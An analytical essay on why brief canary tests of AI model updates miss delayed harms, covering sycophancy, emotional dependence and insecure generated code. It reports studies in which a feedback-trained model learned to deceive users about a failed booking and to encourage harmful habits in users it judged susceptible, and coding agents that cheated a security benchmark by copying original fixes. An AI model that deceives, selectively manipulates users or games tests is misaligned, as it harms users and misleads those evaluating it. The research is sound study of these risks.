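People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also trusted it more. But they were 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single answer. Sycophantic answers reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the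 other. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

If a company had run the live experiment as a canary with only 800 users, and judged it by ratings and whether users intended to return, it would have chosen the sycophantic model. To discover the harm, it would have needed to ask users about the quarrel itself.

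However, the comparison was extreme. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have preferred the first simply because the second condemned them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral model, explaining that people often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured what participants said they would do, but didn't check whether anyone came back.

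In a later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

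In another of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A survey question like "Did you like this conversation?" would therefore favour the sycophantic model, while "Did you get useful information?" would show little difference. Over three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful, but were less satisfied with their real social lives, than those who used the neutral one.

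Conlon and Schwardmann found something different. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. Some got an ordinary chatbot, which was already fairly sycophantic. Others got one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their initial leaning.

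Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only weakly significant. So approval doesn't keep rising with sycophancy, at least in decisions like these. It may rise until the model is about as agreeable as people want and then fall. If so, an update that makes a model more flattering could raise an approval metric if the model was blunt before, but lower it if the model was already agreeable.

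In this experiment, the ordinary chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings and made their answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that its useful information outweighed its flattery. The more sycophantic version had almost no moderating effect on people's choices. It also reduced their errors by less than the ordinary version, though the difference was not always significant, and made them more certain of their answers. A company that used customers' confidence as a metric would therefore have picked the wrong version.

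The subject matter probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. People are much more likely to have their pride at stake when they describe a fight with a friend than when they divide up an imaginary investment. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity or ego. A chatbot handles both kinds of conversation, so an update can make its ratings more misleading for one kind but not the other.

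### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how Claude users rated real conversations, focusing on disempowerment. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In one typical pattern, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages and sent them almost word for word.

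The researchers used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

When the text suggested that users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments in ways that weren't true to themselves, ratings were well below average, because many of these users had already expressed regret. Some said of the messages they had sent that "it wasn't me". Ratings were still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People who have come to believe in a conspiracy usually don't know that they have been misled, so they have no reason to complain.

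The thumbs-up share can reflect harms that people come to regret, but only if they regret them before they rate the conversation. If someone rates a conversation on Monday, sends the message on Tuesday and regrets it on Friday, the data will contain only a thumbs-up.

This evidence is observational, so the researchers don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. Severe cases are also rare. Anthropic estimates that they occur in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Their ratings therefore hardly affect Claude's overall thumbs-up share, but they do suggest that a team can't use that share to find such cases.

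Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. They used 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose the best. Letting it choose from more answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The preference model therefore did little to favor or penalize disempowering answers, whereas users' ratings favored them. The researchers warn that the model they used to identify disempowering answers was inconsistent.

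### Learning which users to please

If a company trains a model on user approval, the model may learn to please some users in ways that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model with safety training. Another model played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained Llama to produce more of what was rated good and less of what was rated bad, then repeated the process with new conversations.

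In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking software failed without their seeing it. They gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist about problems such as drug use, and gave good ratings when it encouraged such behavior. The model learned to do this within a few rounds of training.

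Not every user would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

A canary would have a hard time detecting this. If the susceptible 2% went from 70% good ratings to 95% and nothing changed for the rest, the overall share of good ratings would rise by half a point. If therapy-like conversations make up 3% of traffic, the harmful ones are about 1 in 1,700 of all conversations, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 45% chance of seeing one. HH flattered everybody, which is partly why users noticed within a weekend. A model that flattered only the people who enjoy flattery most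 would provoke far fewer complaints.

Standard tests didn't reveal the harm either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in the booking experiment it led the trained model to replace outright lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user.

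The researchers simulated the users in these experiments and deliberately made some of them reward bad behaviour. They got similar results with other small models, the largest being Gemma 2 27B. Their work shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm when some users reward it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

### When a return visit shows usefulness

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether people come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI describes its aim as healthy engagement.

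The argument has some support. Bing preferred sessions per user to queries and revenue for a similar reason, and return visits would probably have exposed its bug in time. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people tended to ask for the chatbot in the tasks where they later found it more useful. They were also 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

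Return metrics can improve when a model gets worse. HH beat the other candidates on daily return, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less likely to apologise.

A return visit shows usefulness mainly when the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who asks for train times finds out at the station whether they were right and will stop asking if they keep being wrong, but a user who asks whether they were right to shout at their sister may never learn that an apology would have gone better. The user must also find out soon enough. Kohavi and colleagues expected unhappy searchers to move to a competitor over time, but a two-day canary ends before most of them leave.

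For return visits to indicate quality, people must also be free to go elsewhere, and the product mustn't create the need that brings them back. A search engine's users can switch easily, and a bad result doesn't make them lonelier. But a chatbot that discourages someone from making up with a friend may harm them in a way that gives them more reason to return.

A service's overall return rate combines groups of users who may respond differently to an update. Suppose 90% of users come for practical tasks and 10% for personal advice, and half of each group returns on a given day. An update makes the model slightly worse at tasks and more flattering, so the return rate falls to 49.5% among task users and rises to 56% among advice users. The overall rate rises from 50% to 50.15%. If the company measures the groups separately, it can detect the fall in a small canary that includes about 80,000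 task users. The rise among advice users remains ambiguous, because either better advice or more flattery would produce it.

The pressure to raise engagement didn't end with HH. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at resisting delusions. Some users complained that it was cold and said they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could reach that goal by making ChatGPT more useful, but a team that has to meet it will find it harder to release a more honest model if fewer people come back the next day.

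## Emotional dependence that builds over weeks

People may return to a chatbot every day because it is useful or because they have come to need it. The return rate rises either way, and it can take weeks or months to tell the two apart. Emotional dependence is therefore a delayed harm. Its cause is present during the canary window, but most of its signs appear after the window closes.

Many people use chatbots in ways that could lead to dependence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. These figures don't show how many people had become dependent.

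### Telling dependence from heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) uses a questionnaire to score emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they feel they need it. It separately measures problematic use, defined as excessive or compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life.

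By this definition, someone who chats with an assistant for ten minutes every night and can't face the evening without it may be emotionally dependent, while a programmer who uses one for eight hours a day and is merely annoyed when it goes down is not. Dependence also differs from satisfaction, since people can need something they no longer enjoy. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. People grow attached to their friends, and Kirk and colleagues point out that this is healthy when the relationship deepens and benefits them.

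Harm begins when a chatbot replaces other people, or when someone keeps returning even though it helps them less and less. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, was sad to be confiding in an AI and felt there was nobody else to talk to.

Questionnaires may miss some emotional dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) finds that young adults' own accounts of their dependence don't closely match existing scales or time spent. A company measuring dependence would have to choose its questions carefully, and it couldn't rely on hours of use instead.

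### How many cases begin within the window

Suppose an update will eventually make some users dependent, and this takes 60 days on average. The simplest assumption is that a user who is going to become dependent is equally likely to do so on any given day, however long they have already used the new version. The onset times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of eventual cases that have begun by day t is:

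1 − e^(−t/60)

A 7-day window contains 11% of the eventual cases and a 28-day window contains 37%. Half of the cases have begun by day 42, and 90% by day 138. If users join the canary steadily over the 28 days instead of all at the start, the 28-day share falls to 20%, because the average user has had the new version for only two weeks.

The 60-day figure is an illustration, because nobody has measured how long onset takes. The exponential assumption also favours the canary, since it makes a user who isn't yet dependent as likely to become so on the first day as on the fiftieth. Dependence may instead develop in stages. A user might first get into the habit of confiding in the chatbot, then stop confiding in friends, and only then feel distressed without it. If each of these three stages takes 20 days on average, the average total is still 60 days, but very few people would get through all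 three in a week.

The table compares the two assumptions for a case where 1% of users would be dependent without the update and the update eventually adds another 1%. The number of answers is how many people in a small canary would have to complete an accurate questionnaire at the end of the window to give 80% power.

| Window | Cases begun, one stage | Answers needed | Cases begun, three stages | Answers needed |
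|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 69,000 | 0.6% | 26 million |
| 28 days | 37% | 6,700 | 17% | 31,000 |
| 90 days | 78% | 1,800 | 83% | 1,600 |

A service with hundreds of millions of users could collect 69,000 answers in a week, but not 26 million. The assumption about stages makes little difference by 90 days.

To measure the cases that appear later, the company needs a long-term holdback, a group of users who stay on the old version after the release. If everyone gets the new version, people in the former control group start to become dependent too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

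### Loyal customers and missing costs

In its early stages, dependence looks like success because it raises engagement metrics. The user comes back more often, stays longer and shares more personal details. They may also be seeing less of their friends, which the company's logs don't record.

Distress at losing the model usually comes even later, when the company changes or withdraws it. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o updates couldn't have measured how upset some users would be when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, because nobody in those tests was permanently losing the model.

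This distress can also make the better version look worse in a canary. Suppose an update makes a chatbot less likely to foster dependence. Users in the canary group lose the version they were attached to, while users in the control group keep it. During the first week, the canary group is likely to be unhappier and give lower ratings, even if the new version is better for them in the long run.

Some signs of dependence do appear in conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them, for emotional signs such as loneliness, affection for the chatbot and possible dependence. The study focused on people who talked to ChatGPT by voice, especially about 6,000 of the heaviest users.

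Even among these heavy users, most showed a given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. Over periods of up to three months, rates stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in the users' lives, such as a bereavement, caused the rise.

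The team also received 4,076 responses to a voluntary survey. The heaviest voice users were slightly more likely than other voice users to be upset by changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. They were also slightly more likely to consider it a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

### When liking falls and wanting grows

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether this also happens with chatbots.

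The researchers made five versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B by adding a steering vector to its internal calculations. A steering vector is a fixed pattern of numbers that pushes a model towards a certain behaviour, and they can vary its strength or reverse it. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to a warm one that talked about itself and tried to build a relationship.

The researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to one of the five versions and to either emotional conversations or debates about UK policy. They also randomised whether the model could remember earlier chats. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

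In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. At that rate, the gap would have closed about two weeks later, after the trial had ended. Participants found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

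Each week, participants also rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. However, most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose daily access as the study ended. Over the same four weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the model.

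The relationship-seeking versions also made people 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. But they had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse (0.06 standard deviations) emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign of developing dependence rather than a diagnosis. They estimate that one more person showed it for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, but that result is borderline. The evidence is stronger when a relationship-seeking version with emotional topics is compared with a cold version with political topics, which gave one extra case for every 11 people.

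Two groups of about 1,500 people would be enough to detect one extra case in 23, according to the sample-size formula. A canary could easily include that many, but it would have to run for about four weeks, with a weekly question about separation distress. A 7-day canary would collect only one answer per person, which can't show whether wanting is growing.

A small increase in warmth may matter more than an extreme one. Engagement and attachment both peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version and were lower with the most intense one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that peak. An update that made such a model slightly warmer would probably do well in a short canary while increasing attachment.

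The trial doesn't show what happens to the most vulnerable users, because it sampled the general population under careful supervision. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users, which reflect concerns that chatbots keep users engaged at the expense of safety. The trial can't confirm or refute these allegations.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the study.

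The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) linked voice chatbots to less emotional dependence than text. Its analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, but the chatbot they were assigned affected that time. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can create differences that the treatment didn't cause. The revised paper reports no significant effects of either the assigned chatbot or the topic on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use.

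People who used the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users in the trial socialised less by the end and became more dependent. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the five minutes, so this is only a correlation.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline average of 1.45 out of 5 includes any dependence that developed in that week.

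With about 327 people per version, a simple comparison of dependence scores has 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Adjusting for first-week scores would increase power somewhat, but a smaller effect could still go unnoticed. Participants also averaged little more than five minutes a day.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined whom the same 981 people would want to talk to about personal matters. Over the 28 days, their preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Preference is a different outcome from dependence, so this finding doesn't contradict the revised analysis.

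A preference for AI can also form quickly. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect may fade, and the comparison was with a stranger rather than a friend.

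*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that such shifts build on each other. Someone who uses a chatbot for everyday tasks happens to mention a problem, gets a kind reply and is then more likely to bring the chatbot their next problem. If that is right, a company could get an early warning by asking users about their preferences during a short canary, though it still wouldn't know how many of these users would become dependent.

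### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than companionship.

Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect, about enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Working hours, mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

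The difference in daily social contact between the groups grew over the two weeks, so a shorter test would have found a smaller one. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used it. This may be because the chatbot gradually becomes part of someone's routine, but long-standing users may also differ from newer ones in other ways.

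Two weeks after the trial, the people who had stopped using AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey, and more of them came from the two-week group. Participants also knew their group and had agreed to accept $40 a week to give up AI, so expectations may have influenced their answers. The trial supports the idea that chatbots displace human contact, but it doesn't show that users were emotionally dependent.

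### Do lonely people simply use chatbots more?

If lonely people seek out chatbots, heavy users will look lonelier in surveys even if the chatbot has no effect on them. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to separate the effect of loneliness on chatbot use from the effect of chatbot use on loneliness by following more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. They surveyed the participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

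Folk and Dunn found that increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later connection. People chose how much to use the chatbots, so neither result proves causation.

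*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who were more socially involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

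This fits a gradual loss of human contact, but the researchers measured time with others and final well-being in the same survey. Depression might instead have led some people to withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. More than 60% of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

Other studies have found benefits. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people were less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, and loneliness was measured right after the conversation, when any comfort would be freshest. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year college students texted daily with a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend"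 and became no less lonely.

These results can all be true. A conversation may comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely over a year. It may also help a person who has nobody to call, but replace time with a friend for someone who does. In a single trial, Kirk and colleagues similarly found that relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after each conversation but brought no lasting benefit.

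### Two versions of the same model

A company deciding on a release needs to know whether the new version causes more dependence than the old one. Most of this research compares different amounts of AI use instead of different versions. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it. Folk and Dunn compared people who used chatbots to different degrees, as did Zhang and colleagues.

Kirk and colleagues come closest to testing an update, because all their participants used the same model, set to different degrees of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also made a direct comparison, between sycophantic and neutral chatbots over three weeks. But both teams deliberately created large differences in behaviour. A routine update usually changes behaviour much less, and in several ways at once.

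Suppose two successive versions differ in their effect on loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect Zhao and colleagues found when they took AI away altogether. Detecting that difference takes about 40,000 people per group if the company compares only their final scores. Academic trials rarely reach that size, but a canary on a large service easily could.

Assigning users to a canary at random also keeps the results from being skewed if lonely people use chatbots more. To detect dependence, though, the company would have to run the canary for months and ask users about their lives outside the product. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Those who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone who uses the product.

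## Flaws in generated code that surface later

Code that a model writes stays in use long after the conversation ends, so a bad update can leave faults in other people's software. Some faults show immediately. If a program won't start, the developer sees an error and rejects the change, which lowers the share of accepted suggestions.

Other faults show only when the faulty line runs. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that Devin, a coding agent, made to the open-source project Firecrawl. The change used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line, yet the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. The longest delays come from code that does what its user asked but also lets an attacker in, and from code that works but makes every later change harder.

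### A login that works for the wrong person

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to let users log in with a passkey, a credential that a phone or computer stores in place of a password. The assistant writes one function that registers a passkey to an account and another that logs the owner in with it. Both work, but the first never checks whether the person registering the passkey is logged in to that account, so a stranger can add a passkey to the administrator's account and take it over.

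| Live metric | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion accepted | Yes | The developer tries the login and it works |
| Tests passed | All | The tests register a passkey and log in with it, but none tries to register one as a stranger |
| Error rate and latency | Normal | The code runs without errors |
| Rating | Thumbs-up, if any | The feature took minutes instead of hours |
| User returned | Yes | The developer has another feature to build |

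Users noticed when Claude Code became forgetful in spring 2026, but a permission check missing from generated code doesn't inconvenience the developer. A model that included the check would get the same live metrics, or slightly worse ones if the extra code took longer to write.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, includes a flaw in an application called MyTube that let people who hadn't logged in gain administrator rights through passkey registration. The list attributes the faulty code to Claude Code.

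### How few flaws surface in two weeks

Suppose an update raises the share of accepted changes with an exploitable flaw from 2% to 3%. Over 100,000 accepted changes, that is 1,000 extra flaws. If the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two years, the share discovered within t days of acceptance is 1 − e^(−t/730). If developers accept all the changes on the first day of a 14-day window, 1.9% of the extra flaws, or about 19, are discovered before it ends. If they accept the changes steadily over the 14 days, about 10 are.

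| Time since the code was accepted | Extra flaws found, 6-month average | 2-year average | 4.1-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 74 | 19 | 9 |
| 90 days | 389 | 116 | 58 |
| 1 year | 865 | 393 | 216 |
| 2 years | 982 | 632 | 385 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 918 | 703 |

Even if the team could trace every discovered flaw to the right version, its evidence would be weak. If the canary and the control each produce 100,000 changes on the first day, and flaws take an average of two years to discover, then after 14 days the control would have about 38 discovered flaws and the canary about 57. The difference is just under two standard errors, so a significance test would have about an even chance of detecting it. If developers instead accept the changes steadily over the 14 days, the chance falls to a little over one in four.

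Without such records, people can't distinguish the extra flaws from older ones. If the old version had been producing 100,000 changes a fortnight for many years, people would be discovering about 2,000 of its flaws every fortnight. That number varies by about 45 through chance alone, so nobody would notice another 19.

Restoring the old model on day 14 stops the update from adding more flaws, but it doesn't remove the code developers have already accepted. About 980 of the 1,000 extra flaws would remain undiscovered in customers' programs.

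### Measured lifetimes

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox. They used each project's change history to estimate how long vulnerabilities stayed in the code before someone fixed them. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years. Project averages ranged from 758 days in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

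The estimated lifetime of a single vulnerability can be years off. But when the researchers checked their method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was known, the average estimate was only 117 days too high. An exponential distribution fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, a range that covers 98% of them.

These figures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, so the true average is probably longer. The projects are also old, large and written in C or C++, whereas a flaw in a small web application might be found sooner, or might never be found because nobody looks for it. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found average vulnerability lifespans of 847 to 1,473 days in different collections of reusable software packages.

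The best evidence on the persistence of flaws in AI-written code comes from Liu and colleagues. They collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) whose records named one of five AI coding tools, and ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit. About 1.7% of the commits introduced at least one possible security problem. That is close to the 2% in the example, but many of these problems are risky coding practices rather than holes an attacker could use immediately.

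Of all the tracked problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If every problem had the same constant chance of being removed each month, far fewer of the older ones would remain. Most problems seem to disappear early, because developers fix them or happen to rewrite the code, and the rest stay. However, 89% of the problems were untidy code, such as unused variables, and security flaws may follow a different pattern.

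The AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The study had no comparison group of human-written commits, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

### Working code and secure code

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how often working code from coding agents is insecure. For each of its 186 tasks, the researchers chose a feature that programmers had once written insecurely and later fixed. They removed the feature from the project and asked a coding agent to write it again, with a general reminder about security but no mention of the original flaw. Each task has one set of tests for whether the feature works and another for whether the flaw is back.

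In one task, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password check for Django, a framework for building websites. The check worked, but it sometimes returned early, and an attacker could use the timing difference to discover which usernames existed. A latency metric would have recorded the flaw as a small improvement. Across all tasks, 57.0% of this agent's solutions worked and only 11.8% were also secure.

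Newer models do much better. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives results from September 2026 at Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
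| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |

The share of secure solutions nearly doubled from Fable 5.0 to Fable 5.1. If developers accept whatever passes the functional tests, the share of accepted solutions that were insecure fell from 68% to 57%. But Fable 5.1 also solved many more tasks, so the share of all tasks that ended in working but insecure code rose from 41% to 50%. An update can make each accepted solution less likely to be insecure and still increase the total number of flaws, because developers accept more of the model's code.

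These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because a human programmer had already made a security mistake in every task. The benchmark is also too small to detect modest regressions. With about 180 tasks and a secure rate near 37%, comparing two versions as separate groups reliably detects only differences of about 14 percentage points or more.

Changes in scoring can reverse a small difference between model versions. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reported in April that the secure rate in Claude Code fell from 10.1% with Opus 4.5 to 8.4% with Opus 4.6. On Endor Labs' June leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the rate for the same two runs rose from 8.4% to 10.6%. Each difference amounts to three or four tasks. Agents also cheat by looking up the original fix in the project's history, as Opus 4.6 did on 163 of 200 tasks in one test. Compagna's team excludes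 any cheated solutions it catches.

The security company Veracode found less progress in its own tests. The average pass rate for more than 100 models was 56% in July (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*), up from 55% a year earlier (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). An average over so many models can stay flat while the best ones improve. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that Claude and GPT-6 led Veracode's ranking.

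A canary might even lead a team to reject a safer version. When the agent in the SusVibes study was told to list likely security weaknesses before writing any code, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked at all fell from 57% to 50%. A canary that counted passed tests would need only about 400 tasks to detect that fall, and the team would roll back the more secure version.

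### Code that becomes hard to change

Some code has no security holes but takes its owners extra time later because it is long, repetitive or difficult to follow. A canary would measure the time saved in writing this code, but not the extra time its owners spend on it over the following months.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Adopters added several times as much code in the first month as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%, and both stayed up.

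A two-week canary would end before the slowdown began. The researchers estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the amount of code added later by about 65%, but the observed increase in complexity was too small to explain the whole slowdown. Part of it may have occurred because some developers stopped using Cursor.

The projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. The increase in warnings came largely from having more code, but complexity was still about 9% higher after the researchers allowed for project size and growth. Most of the projects that adopted Cursor did so between August 2024 and March 2025, so the results describe much older models than today's.

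A controlled experiment in *Echoes of AI* (2025) found no consistent difference in how easily developers could build on code written with or without an AI assistant. Its 151 participants were nearly all professionals. Some first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without the assistant. Others were then randomly assigned these solutions and extended them without AI.

The two results are compatible. A feature written with AI may be about as easy to extend as one written without it, even if a project becomes harder to work on after taking in several times as much code for a month. If so, testing individual changes won't reveal the problem, and a company would have to follow whole projects for months to find it.

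Some evidence favours AI-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that AI-written commits preceded human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The researchers think this is mainly because developers give agents a lot of bug-fixing and maintenance work.

### Tracing a flaw to a model version

A company can learn from a flaw that surfaces after two years only if it knows which version of which model wrote the faulty line. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes how its researchers start with the commit that fixed a vulnerability, use the project's history to find the commit that introduced it, and look there for the signature of an AI tool. A language model then checks whether the AI-written code caused the vulnerability.

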